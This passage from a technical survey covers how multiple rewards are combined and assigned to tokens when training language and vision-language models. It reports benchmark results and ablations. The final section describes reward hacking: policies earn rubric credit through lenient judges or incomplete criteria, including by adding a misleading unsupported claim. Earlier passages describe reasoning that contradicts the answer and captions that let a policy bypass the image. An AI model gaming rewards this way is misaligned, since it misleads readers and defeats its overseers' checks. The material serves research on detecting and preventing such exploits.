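Some compromises are out of reach for a weighted sum whatever the weights. Suppose a policy can describe the library chart in three ways. A detailed description scores 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for brevity, a terse one scores 0.2 and 0.9, and a medium one scores 0.5 on both. The weights on detail and brevity add up to 1:

| Weight on detail | Detailed | Medium | Terse |
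|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The medium description never gets the highest score, even though it is briefer than the detailed one and more detailed than the terse one. On a graph of detail against brevity, it lies below the straight line between the other two, and no weighted sum can rank such a point first. If a GRPO group contains one description of each kind and the weights are equal, the medium one gets an advantage of −1.15, so training makes it less likely.

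A multiplier doesn't solve this by itself, because the objective is still a weighted sum at any fixed value of the multiplier. Training may swing between detailed and terse descriptions or settle on a mixture. A policy that wrote 57% detailed descriptions and 43% terse ones would average about 0.5 for brevity and 0.6 for detail. Its averages would beat the medium description's, but every reader would get either a detailed description or a terse one. To get balanced descriptions, a trainer could reward each one by the lower of its two scores, which is 0.5 for the medium description and 0.2 for the others.

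It isn't clear how often real policies have such dents in their trade-off curves. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' results, the point for γ = 0.5 lies below the line between its neighbors, but by less than the usual variation between runs.

### Whose priorities the weights encode

The people who set the weights are rarely the model's users. In HealthBench, physicians assigned the points. For a user who feels jittery after combining cough syrup with energy drinks, advice to cut down on caffeine is worth 9 points and advice to check the syrup's ingredients is worth 7. Relying on medical judgment seems appropriate for safety, but a user might value a short or reassuring answer more.

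In Scale AI's image dataset, contributors gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5. The average weight was 3.77 for instruction following, 3.58 for truthfulness, 3.40 for visual perception and 2.30 for style. But an aspect's total weight depends as much on how many criteria it has as on their average weight. Contributors wrote about three times as many criteria for visual perception as for truthfulness, so, probably without anyone intending it, visual perception accounts for about 32% of the dataset's total weight and truthfulness for 11%.

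POW3R gives every category in a prompt the same share of the total weight. If a rubric covers truthfulness and style, the two count equally, even though contributors gave style much lower weights. The method therefore preserves people's priorities within a category but not between categories.

Thresholds also require judgment. NVIDIA's researchers chose the 4,000-token limit, and the team behind the preference-pair method set its harm limit at 1.495 because they thought this balanced harm and helpfulness well. Still, outsiders can more easily understand and dispute a limit on a rate, such as 1% of responses, than a weight of 0.3.

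Users can set some priorities themselves. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within spending limits that can change from one task to the next. During training, each budget has its own multiplier, which rises when the agent overspends more often than the trainer allows. The user can then choose the limit for a task, though the trainer still decides how often the agent may exceed it.

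## Sending each reward to the words it concerns

Weights, multipliers and separate normalization determine how much each reward contributes to a response's advantage. GRPO and GDPO give every token in the response this advantage, although a verifier may check only a few of them. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool call that has all the right arguments but lacks a required "think" tag. The penalty for the missing tag also counts against the correct arguments.

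The chart request has the same problem. In the original group of four responses, the one-sentence response has no bullets and omits the largest value. GDPO gives it an advantage of −1.87 before batch scaling, so training discourages every word of it, even though the sentence is true. The vague response gets 0.13, so training slightly encourages all of it, including the bullet that mentions 2022 without giving the figure of 365,000.

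Such conflicts are common. In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with rubrics. In about half of the rollouts, the overall advantage had the opposite sign to the credit for at least one criterion. In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a group in which two of four rollouts meet a minor criterion but score below average overall, so training discourages the only responses that meet it. This or a similar problem affected at least one criterion in more than a quarter of their training samples.

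These errors tend to cancel over many rollouts. Correct arguments appear both with and without the tag, so the format reward makes them more likely about as often as it makes them less likely. Spreading credit evenly therefore mainly makes learning slower and noisier, and placing it more precisely should help most with speed.

Wu and colleagues' 2023 reward models scored separate parts of a response, but annotators first had to mark the errors. Newer methods find the relevant words automatically.

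### Rereading a response with one constraint removed

Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO (Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization), first standardizes each reward separately, as GDPO does. It then takes these steps for each constraint that some rollouts in the group meet and others fail:

1. Remove that constraint from a copy of the prompt.
2. Feed the finished response through the model twice, once after the full prompt and once after the shortened one. The model writes nothing new, but it produces a prediction for the next token at every position.
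3. Measure how much the two predictions differ at each token.
4. Shift the constraint's advantage toward the tokens where they differ most.

Finally, MRTPO adds up the advantages from all the constraints at each token and rescales them over the batch.

One training prompt asks about balanced diets for athletes and requires the response to end with "Is there anything else I can help with?" The model would be much less likely to predict those words without that requirement, so they should receive more of the credit for meeting it than the rest of the response.

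The measure of difference, q, is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is the square root of the two predictions' average KL divergence from their midpoint, divided by ln 2. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The weight of a token is

w = (1 − β) + β × q / mean(q)

where the mean covers the whole response and β is the share of the advantage that follows the distance. The team set β to 0.5, so every token keeps at least half of its even share. The weights average 1, which keeps the response's total credit fixed.

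Suppose a request asks for a bullet point that gives the library's largest yearly figure, and the response consists of three tokens: a bullet marker, "Peak" and a full stop. It earns an advantage of 0.9 for the format and −0.9 for omitting the figure. With these made-up distances, the mean for each constraint is 0.3:

| Token | Format distance | Format weight | Figure distance | Figure weight | Total advantage |
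|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet marker | 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| "Peak" | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Full stop | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.9 |

GDPO would give all three tokens an advantage of zero. MRTPO encourages the bullet marker and discourages the full stop, which came where the figure should have been. The distances determine only where the credit goes, and the verifier's verdict still determines whether it is positive or negative.

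### How well the distances find the right words

For many constraints, the words that the verifier checks are known, so Zhai and colleagues could test whether the distances pointed to them. These are some of the results for constraints that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses met:

| Constraint | Share of distance on the checked words | Share of tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% | 9.1 |
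| Title | 24.5% | 3.2% | 7.6 |
| Keyword | 8.6% | 2.7% | 3.2 |
| Bullet lines | 89.4% | 86.3% | 1.0 |
| All constraints met | 27.6% | 10.1% | 2.7 |

At β = 0.5, a ratio of 9.1 gives the end phrase about five times the credit it would get from an even split. But across all constraints, almost three quarters of the distance fell outside the checked words, so the method concentrates credit only loosely. When a response broke a constraint, the distance moved to where the missing content belonged, such as the opening token when the response lacked quotation marks.

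A large change in prediction doesn't always identify the words that matter. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) found that in mathematical reasoning, information about the outcome often changed predictions most at words that had easy substitutes. Its method does the reverse of MRTPO by giving these words less credit, and it improves on GRPO. Both findings may hold, because a constraint often concerns exact wording, while a proof can be worded in many ways.

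### Small gains and faster learning

Zhai and colleagues trained two models on 6,998 prompts, each with five to 13 constraints that programs can check. They repeated the training with five random seeds per method. The table gives the average of seven scores from four tests, and the per-prompt accuracy on IFBench, with standard deviations across seeds:

| Training | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen3-4B, IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench |
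|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.2 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| GRPO | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 35.9 ± 2.1 |
| GDPO | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 36.4 ± 1.6 | 35.7 ± 2.6 |
| MRTPO | 62.5 ± 0.3 | 57.4 ± 0.6 | 38.8 ± 1.5 | 38.9 ± 2.0 |

For both models, GDPO's average lead over GRPO is smaller than the spread between seeds, so normalizing the rewards separately made no detectable difference. One likely reason is that every reward here is 0 or 1, so none can dominate the others by having a larger range.

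MRTPO leads GDPO by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B, about three times the standard error, so this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.7-point lead for Qwen2.5-7B could be due to chance. Most of the improvement comes from IFBench, which accounts for two of the seven scores. Without those two scores, MRTPO leads by 0.7 points for Qwen3-4B and trails by 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B. On AdvancedIF, the share of responses that met every criterion rose by at most half a point.

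The effect on training speed is clearer. By step 200 of 300, Qwen3-4B trained with MRTPO had passed the final IFBench scores of the other methods. Each step takes 10% to 20% longer because of the rereading, but reaching those scores still took roughly a fifth to a quarter less time than the other methods' full runs. In tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required format in 97% of test cases after ten steps of MRTPO, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO. By step 100, MRTPO and GDPO had similar accuracy.

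Two further experiments tested whether the placement of credit caused the gains. On a task of turning questions into database queries, MRTPO scored 73.2% and GDPO 71.6%. Shuffling MRTPO's weights within each response lowered its score to 71.0%. Using one shared set of weights gave 72.6%, so more than half of the gain over GDPO remained without separate weights for each reward.

*CoCA* applies nearly the same idea to rubrics scored by a judge, with a larger gain. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 64.5% on seven medical and science tests, compared with 60.3% when credit was spread evenly. When the criteria shared weights, the average was 61.7%, so most of the gain came from separating the criteria. With shuffled weights, it was 53.1%, below the untrained model's 55.3%, which suggests that misplacing credit can be worse than spreading it evenly.

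Results from a method's own developers may not carry over to other setups. *CoRT*, a July 2026 method that processes the response again with all the criteria removed at once, reports an average gain of 4.4 points over GRPO. It scored slightly below GRPO in Zhai and colleagues' runs and 0.4 points above it in Zhu and colleagues' runs. No other team has yet published a similar check of MRTPO.

### Training a model to find the words

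*Rubrics to Tokens* trains a separate model to find the relevant words. The training data is 62,714 responses in which a language model marked the text that met or broke a given constraint. To get enough failures, the team either had GPT-5.2 minimally edit good responses to break one constraint, or left a constraint out of the prompt when generating a response.

During reinforcement learning, this model estimates each token's relevance to each constraint, from 0 to 1. The estimate counts as positive if the response met the constraint and negative if it didn't. The method standardizes these values within the response, averages them over the constraints and adds half the result to the usual advantage. Standardized values average to zero, so this method also redistributes credit among the tokens without changing the total.

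With an all-or-nothing reward, the method raised three models' average per-prompt accuracy on four tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It increased compute by 8.5%. Random relevance scores lowered Qwen3-4B's IFEval score from 83.0 to 70.4, which also suggests that misplaced credit is harmful.

*Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Rubrics to Tokens*, later reran that paper's method and reported less favorable results. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method averaged 37.7 across seven tests, compared with 41.7 for GRPO with a fractional reward. With Qwen3-4B, it averaged 62.5, within 0.3 points of GRPO with either a fractional or an all-or-nothing reward. Training a separate relevance model therefore hasn't shown a reliable advantage.

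### Using a teacher's predictions

Zheng and colleagues' own method, CC-OPD, is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable each token is given the full prompt. It repeats the calculation with each constraint removed in turn. For constraint i, the effect on a token is

δ_i = ln(teacher's probability with every constraint / teacher's probability without constraint i)

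and the token's reward is

reward = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability) + 2 × (sum of all δ_i, limited to between −5 and 5)

The first term is ordinary distillation. If the teacher gives a bullet marker a probability of 0.6 with the format constraint and 0.1 without it, δ is 1.79. If no other constraint affects that token, the second term adds about 3.6 to its reward.

Unlike in MRTPO, no verifier checks the response during this training. The teacher's preferences determine both where credit goes and whether it is positive or negative, so the student can learn the teacher's mistakes. The trainer also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

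| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 59.4 |
| GRPO, fractional reward | 41.7 | 62.4 |
| Ordinary distillation | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| CC-OPD | 51.4 | 64.3 |
| Teacher | 57.8 | 62.8 |

The smaller student's teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with GRPO on the same prompts, so the comparison with GRPO reflects both the stronger teacher and the placement of credit. The comparison with ordinary distillation is fairer, and CC-OPD leads by 3.8 and 2.4 points. The smaller student beat its teacher on MulDimIF, 72.9 to 70.1, but trailed it on the other six tests.

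The small student scored 50.5 when all the constraints were removed at once, so most of the gain over ordinary distillation didn't depend on separating them. Removing them all at once takes only two passes through the teacher, while removing each one separately takes about eight per response, because the training prompts average 7.25 constraints.

The teacher doesn't have to be stronger than the student. CC-OPD still reached 37.7 and 61.9 when its teacher was a frozen copy of the untrained student. But using a model as its own teacher can also lower its average, which fell from 55.3% to 50.4% when Zhu and colleagues trained a model to match the predictions it made after seeing the rubric.

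### Constraints without a location

A limit on total length applies to the whole response. A trainer could penalize the words after the 79th in the long chart description, but cutting a clause near the beginning would also have fixed the length. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tie length to particular words, and they recommend spreading that reward evenly across the response.

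The weight formula doesn't do this automatically. It divides by the mean distance, so tiny differences can produce very uneven weights even when removing the word limit barely changes any prediction. Some of those differences may be rounding errors. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) explains that a model's predictions vary slightly with how the software batches and splits the text.

*Rubrics to Tokens* labels every token as relevant to constraints on tone, word count or overall structure. If the relevance scores are equal, standardizing them gives zero, so the constraint affects only the response's overall advantage. This makes sense for tone, which may depend on a greeting as well as word choice throughout. The label is too broad for other constraints, such as writing entirely in capitals. If a few words are in lowercase, the trained model marks the whole response as relevant, although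 a program could find those words exactly.

Some constraints can be tied to specific words only when a response breaks them. If a prompt bans the word "ride", each use of it is an error, but a response that avoids it has no particular token to credit. Missing content is harder to locate. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the response lacked a required table, and the table constraint had its largest effect on "These", the first word of the closing paragraph. Making "These" less likely there could let the policy start a table instead, but it doesn't train the policy to write one.

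## Rewards for models that take images

A response can obey every constraint on its wording and still describe the image incorrectly. For the library chart, a policy could write three bullet points in 60 words, name the peak of 365,000, and wrongly add that loans rose in 2020. This response meets three of the four requirements, so a fractional reward gives it 0.75, the same score as the accurate 89-word description.

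### Tests that use images

Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, give an example in which a system message requires a location tag and the picture shows an orange. The model writes the tag correctly but calls the fruit a banana. Their benchmark, VSysBench, contains 2,258 pairs, each with a system message and a question about an image. It runs each pair twice, once with a user who tells the model to ignore the system message. A judge scores compliance and correctness separately, and the joint score counts correctness only if the response complied.

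GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 tie for the best joint score, at 36.2%. When the user didn't object to the system message, GPT-5.4 complied 83.5% of the time and averaged 48.4% for correctness. Its joint score in those cases was 40.9%, close to the roughly 40.4% expected if compliance and correctness were unrelated, so its compliance is almost no help in predicting whether it read the picture correctly.

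GPT-5.4 scored 75.7% on the underlying questions with a default system prompt. Some of the drop to 48.4% may come from grading, because the benchmark's reference answers were rewritten to fit each system message.

Constraints that depend on the image were the hardest kind for most of the 16 models. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B had a joint score of 22.2% on them, compared with 35.7% on format constraints. GPT-5.4, however, did slightly worse on constraints about background knowledge than on those that depend on the image. *Video-IFBench* (2026) found a similar gap for video, where models did much worse on content constraints than on format constraints.

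The best-known test, MM-IFEval (Ding and colleagues, 2025), has 300 prompts with constraints on the output and 100 questions that depend mainly on seeing the picture correctly. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has 1,279 prompts in Chinese and English, and programs can check the responses. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) has 102 tasks in which the model must learn a rule or procedure from images and apply it to a new image.

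| Test | What the score counts | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEval | Constraints met and questions answered | Qwen3.5-9B 63.0, MiniCPM-V-4.5 62.6 |
| MM-IFEval-Pro | Average share of constraints met | Qwen3-VL-8B 78.7 |
| MIA-Bench | Layered instructions about an image | Qwen3-VL-8B 84.9, InternVL3.5-8B 82.1 |
| VSysBench | Correctness of responses that comply | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 36.2 |
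| MMCL-Bench | Tasks solved completely | GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning 26.5 |

None of these results covers the newest models of late 2026. The tests also count different things, so the low scores on the last two don't mean that GPT-5.4 follows instructions worse than an 8-billion-parameter model. Scores on the same test can also differ between teams. For example, InternVL3.5-8B scored 47.1 on MM-IFEval in one evaluation and 56.1 in another.

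A model can sometimes pass these tests by guessing from the text. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) therefore introduces VC-IFEval, a 300-item test that compares a model's responses with and without the image. If the response with the image isn't better, the model probably wasn't using it.

### Constraints on the words and on the picture

Xiao and colleagues also trained models with GRPO on 13,547 prompts, using programs to compute a fractional reward. Most of the constraints concern the output, but some of the data is also used to test whether the model read the image correctly. For chart questions, one program checks that the answer appears in the required wrapper, and another compares the number in the answer with the recorded value.

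Images can contain instructions too. In one prompt, the image shows a printed request to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, and the user asks for the text in the image. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "Negative". After training, it copied out the request, as the user had asked. A program checks the response against the printed text, allowing differences of up to about 10%.

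Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the team's own test from 78.7 to 89.3. The model's score for output constraints on MM-IFEval rose by almost four points, but its score on questions about the picture barely changed.

In *VISA*, Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to write constraints that suit each image. A 27-billion-parameter model examines the image and drops kinds of constraint that don't fit it, such as those about object positions for a close-up portrait. It can also propose new kinds, each with a program or a judge prompt to check it. The system started with 76 kinds of constraint and ended with 310. Of the 234 additions, 175 concern objects' attributes or positions.

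VISA uses a fractional reward that counts constraints on both the text and the image. The prompts have nearly five constraints on average, so a response that gets one visual detail wrong typically loses about a fifth of the reward.

These are the MM-IFEval results from both teams:

| Model | Training | Output constraints | Questions about the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 61.3 | 51 |
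| | GRPO on MM-IFEval-Pro's prompts | 65.0 | 52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | None | 51.6 | 34 |
| | GRPO on MM-IFEval-Pro's prompts | 55.9 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 62.7 | 55 |
| | Fine-tuning on an earlier dataset | 65.7 | 46 |
| | Fine-tuning on VISA's data | 67.2 | 54 |
| | Reinforcement learning on VISA's data | 66.9 | 59 |

Fine-tuning on the earlier dataset, MM-IFInstruct, made Qwen3.5-4B better at following output constraints but nine points worse at answering questions about the image. A simplified version of VISA that generated its data in a single pass had the same effect and also scored 46. Training a model to follow constraints can therefore make it worse at reading the image.

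VISA's reinforcement learning avoided this loss, but the rise from 55 to 59 is only four questions out of 100 and could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues didn't test constraints on the text alone, so it isn't clear how much the image-based constraints contributed.

### Correctness by rule or by reward model

Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, describe a method from Zoom called HARMO, which adds three reward components:

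1. Correctness. If the question has a known answer, a rule checks the response and gives 1 or 0. For open-ended questions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores the response.
2. Format. The response earns credit for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags, and loses credit otherwise.
3. Length. A wrong answer loses credit if it is shorter than the shortest correct answer in its group.

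About three quarters of the 21,192 training questions have answers that a rule can check, mostly in mathematics. The length component is there because the policy's responses kept getting shorter during training, and many were incomplete. For a wrong answer of length L, it is

length reward = −min(max(L_min − L, 0), P)

where L_min is the length of the shortest correct response in the group and P is the largest penalty allowed. Correct answers get no penalty, however short they are.

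Suppose P is 0.5 and all four rollouts for a question use the right format. HARMO subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Tokens | Correctness | Length reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Second | 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Third | 80 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| Fourth | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |

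Without the length component, both wrong answers would get −0.5. The penalty discourages the short one more, but it also lowers the group's mean and so discourages the long one less. A wrong answer can avoid the penalty just by reaching 120 tokens, even if its reasoning is no better.

If the formula counts tokens and P is 0.5, an answer that is one token too short loses as much as one that is 40 too short, because of the cap. Gulhane and Indurthi don't include the value of P in their list of training settings.

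The components were added one at a time to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and results were averaged over three runs for each version. MathVerse, MATH-Vision and MathVista test mathematics with pictures, while MMMU and MMMU-Pro cover many subjects.

| Reward | MathVerse | MATH-Vision | MathVista | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 21.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
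| Correctness | 40.4 | 25.5 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 31.0 | 42.5 |
| Correctness and format | 41.9 | 25.9 | 67.4 | 48.0 | 32.1 | 43.1 |
| All three | 44.5 | 24.1 | 68.0 | 47.1 | 31.6 | 43.1 |

The correctness reward alone accounts for 3.2 of the 3.7 points gained on average. The length component raised the MathVerse score by 2.6 points but lowered the MATH-Vision score by 1.8, and the average across the five tests didn't change. The length component may still help keep responses from getting shorter, but these scores don't show that it makes the model more accurate overall.

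Using rules where possible seems to help. When the reward model scored every response, including those with known answers, the average was 41.3. Gulhane and Indurthi also replaced the reward model with a much smaller model that measures how similar a response is to a reference answer. With this model and the rules, the average was 41.9, so a developer without a good reward model for images could still get most of the benefit.

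The paper's headline gains of 9.5% overall and 16% in mathematics are relative, and correspond to 3.7 and 6.3 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.7 points. The table that compares reward models has the MMMU and MMMU-Pro columns swapped relative to the main results. In another table, the larger model's "MMMU" scores are its averages over all five tests.

Gulhane and Indurthi describe their extra rewards as enforcing instruction adherence, but the only instruction these rewards check is the use of tags. They didn't test instruction following, so HARMO provides evidence about combining rewards for visual reasoning, but little about whether a model will keep to a word limit or describe a chart in three bullets.

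Longer responses can lower accuracy on visual tasks. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) trained a model to recognize types of aircraft, flowers, cars and pets. Its accuracy fell as they required more reasoning. Adding a reward for very short reasoning raised accuracy on aircraft from 76.3% to 78.5% and on pets from 86.8% to 87.5%. A geometry problem needs several steps, but a model may recognize an aircraft immediately and then switch to a wrong answer as it continues reasoning. A trainer who mixes both kinds of task would need a different length reward for each.

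### Balancing the qualities of a caption

A caption has no single correct answer, so a trainer has to decide which qualities to reward. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), who developed *BalCapRL* at Apple, reward three of them. A judge first splits the caption into separate statements, then calculates the first two rewards:

precision = true statements about things a viewer could point to / all statements in the caption

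recall = reference caption's statements that the caption covers / all statements in the reference caption

The third reward is a judge's average rating for clarity, fluency and coherence. It becomes zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference, which makes it a conditioned reward.

Suppose the reference caption for the library chart has ten statements. A caption that makes only four statements, all true and all in the reference, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4. A second caption makes 12 statements, nine of them true, and covers eight of the ten in the reference, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.8. The first caption would get the higher reward if only precision counted, and the second would if only recall did.

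The team removed one part at a time and retrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to see what each part does. DCScore measures whether captions are correct and complete, CaptionQA measures how well a reader could answer questions from the caption alone, and CapArena compares captions in pairs for overall preference.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
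| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without recall | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| Without the "point to" rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Rewards added before normalizing | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Removing the language reward produced the best scores on DCScore and CaptionQA but much worse ones on CapArena, because the captions became long lists of details. Judged by the first two tests alone, the language reward would have seemed harmful. When the precision reward was removed, the captions still did well on CapArena but became less accurate than before training.

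Recall seems to matter least. Removing it lowered the CapArena score by 7.3 points, but a difference of that size may be noise, because what appears to be the same full method scored −12.0 in one table and −19.0 in another.

The last row is the strongest result so far in favor of GDPO's separate normalization, though it is a single comparison on one model. Adding the three rewards before normalizing them, as GRPO does, left the model worse on every test than it was before training. The choice of normalization may have mattered more here than on instruction following because BalCapRL's rewards vary continuously and conflict with one another.

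The length condition needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. With only an upper limit, captions shrank to an average of 80 tokens, probably because shorter captions contain fewer errors, and DCScore fell to 39.4. Raising the upper limit from two to three times the reference's length increased DCScore from 52.0 to 54.0 but lowered CapArena from −19.0 to −62.7.

### Reasoning that agrees with the picture and the answer

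A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In an example that Gulhane and Indurthi present as a success, HARMO has to find an angle between a square and an equilateral triangle. It gives the correct answer, 30 degrees, but calculates it as 60 − 90 + 90, which equals 60. This response would still receive the full correctness and format rewards.

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning contradicts its answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about where things are in pictures, with half the reward for a correct answer and half for format. Over 1,000 steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses with such contradictions rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model reasoned that the answer was a lamp, then answered "box", which was correct.

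Their method adds three measures of the reasoning:

- Consistency: a judge reads the reasoning and the answer, without the image, and decides whether one follows from the other.
- Grounding of sentences: a judge that sees the image checks each claim about it.
- Grounding of regions: a program measures how well the boxes that the model draws around objects match the annotated ones.

The first measure, consistency, has to be used with the other two, because reasoning that misreads the picture still counts as consistent if the answer follows from the misreading. The judges' scores count only when the answer is correct, because otherwise the policy could raise them with well-argued wrong answers.

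The method treats these measures as constraints with adjustable multipliers, and sets targets of 95%, 95% and 70%. The team compared this with simply adding the measures to the reward, and with multiplying the reward by them:

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and regions added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and regions multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
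| Separate normalization, fixed multipliers | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate normalization, adjusted multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The version with fixed multipliers is close to GDPO with equal weights, and it removes nearly all the contradictions. Adjusting the multipliers adds 0.9 points of accuracy but makes the reasoning slightly less consistent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right rewards and normalizing each one separately, rather than from treating them as constraints. Even this comparison is inexact, because the versions that add or multiply the rewards left out the sentence check.

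Separate normalization can't help with a measure on which every rollout for a prompt scores the same, because equal scores cancel out with or without it. Kancheti and colleagues argue that it helps in this case too.

The share of accurate visual claims rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, according to a judge not used in training, but remained well below the 95% target. Answer accuracy improved on five of the seven tests and fell on two, and more than half the average gain came from one test, MindCube. The results still suggest that training can reward sound reasoning without sacrificing correct answers.

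### Learning without seeing the images

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hid the pictures during training to test whether a model that gets better at answering questions about pictures has learned to see better. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with GRPO for 100 steps and changed only what came with each question. They then gave every model the same test with real images.

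| Shown with each training question | Accuracy | Gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.5% | – | – |
| The real image | 41.3% | 23.8 points | 100% |
| A text description of the image | 34.6% | 17.1 points | 72% |
| Nothing | 31.2% | 13.7 points | 57% |
| A blank gray image | 30.0% | 12.5 points | 52% |

Models that had never seen a training image recovered about half of the improvement. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with gray images recovered 78% (95% confidence interval: 64% to 92%).

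The models made at least some use of the images. When the team removed the pictures from the test, no model gained more than five points over the starting model. Changes in answer format don't fully explain the result either, because it held on questions where the starting model had already answered in a form the grader could read. Most likely, training made the models better at solving geometry problems, and they combined this skill with the vision they already had. That is a real improvement for someone who only wants correct answers, but it isn't evidence that the models read diagrams more accurately.

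This matters for HARMO, which has a similar reward and starts from the same 3-billion-parameter model. Its largest gain was on MathVerse. Ye, Jiang and colleagues found that the untrained model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy on MathVerse's multiple-choice questions when it was given no image. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it kept 27%. Gulhane and Indurthi didn't train a version without images, so nobody knows how much of HARMO's improvement depended on them. The same is true of VISA's rise from 78.8 to 87.9 on MathVista.

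Training with real images can even make a model worse at reading images. In two runs of 400 steps, accuracy on geometry rose to about 44% and 45%, but accuracy at finding a named point on a graph and reading its coordinates fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The larger model, in its shorter run, improved by 3.5 points on the same skill when trained on real images.

The team then changed the questions but kept the same kind of reward, half for correctness and half for format. Each question asks about a graph of labeled points, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Many graphs come in pairs that differ in one fact. In one pair, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in the first graph and (6, −1) in the second, so a model that ignores the image can't get both right. A trainer could do the same with the library chart by swapping the bars for 2021 and 2022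 and asking which year had the most loans.

After the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on graphs with 8 or 12 points, its accuracy on graphs with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on gray images gave almost none of this gain. Training on the graphs also made the model better at reading named points, a task it wasn't trained on.

Adding a caption to each training image let the policy find the answer in the text and earn nearly the full reward. After 30 steps, its accuracy with images alone had risen by only 12 points, compared with 32 points when it was trained without captions, a difference that the reward alone would not have shown.

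These questions can't replace ordinary training data. Training on graphs alone for 30 steps lowered the model's score on a held-out set of general visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the training mix was one third graph questions and two thirds ordinary ones, the model scored 51.9% on that set and still achieved more than 80% of the graph-only run's improvement on graphs. Graphs of labeled points are also much simpler than photographs, and the team hasn't yet tried the approach on natural images.

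## How models exploit rubric rewards

A policy can earn a rubric reward without answering well, just as a caption can let it earn a reward without using the image. Sometimes the verifier credits a criterion that the response didn't meet. In other cases, the response meets the criteria but is still a worse answer.

Either can happen with the chart request. Suppose one criterion requires the response to state the largest value, 365,000, and the policy writes only "Loans peaked in 2022." A lenient judge might pass this because the sentence identifies the right bar, though a more careful judge would notice that the value is missing.

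Now suppose the rubric covers only length, format and the largest value. The policy writes three short bullets, gives the figure of 365,000, and adds that loans rose because the library opened a new branch, which the chart doesn't show. The response misleads the reader but earns full reward because it meets all three criteria. A better judge of the same criteria wouldn't help, since every verdict is already correct. IF-RLVR's keyword-only answers also resulted from incomplete criteria, as the programs had checked the constraints correctly.

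### Weak and strong verifiers

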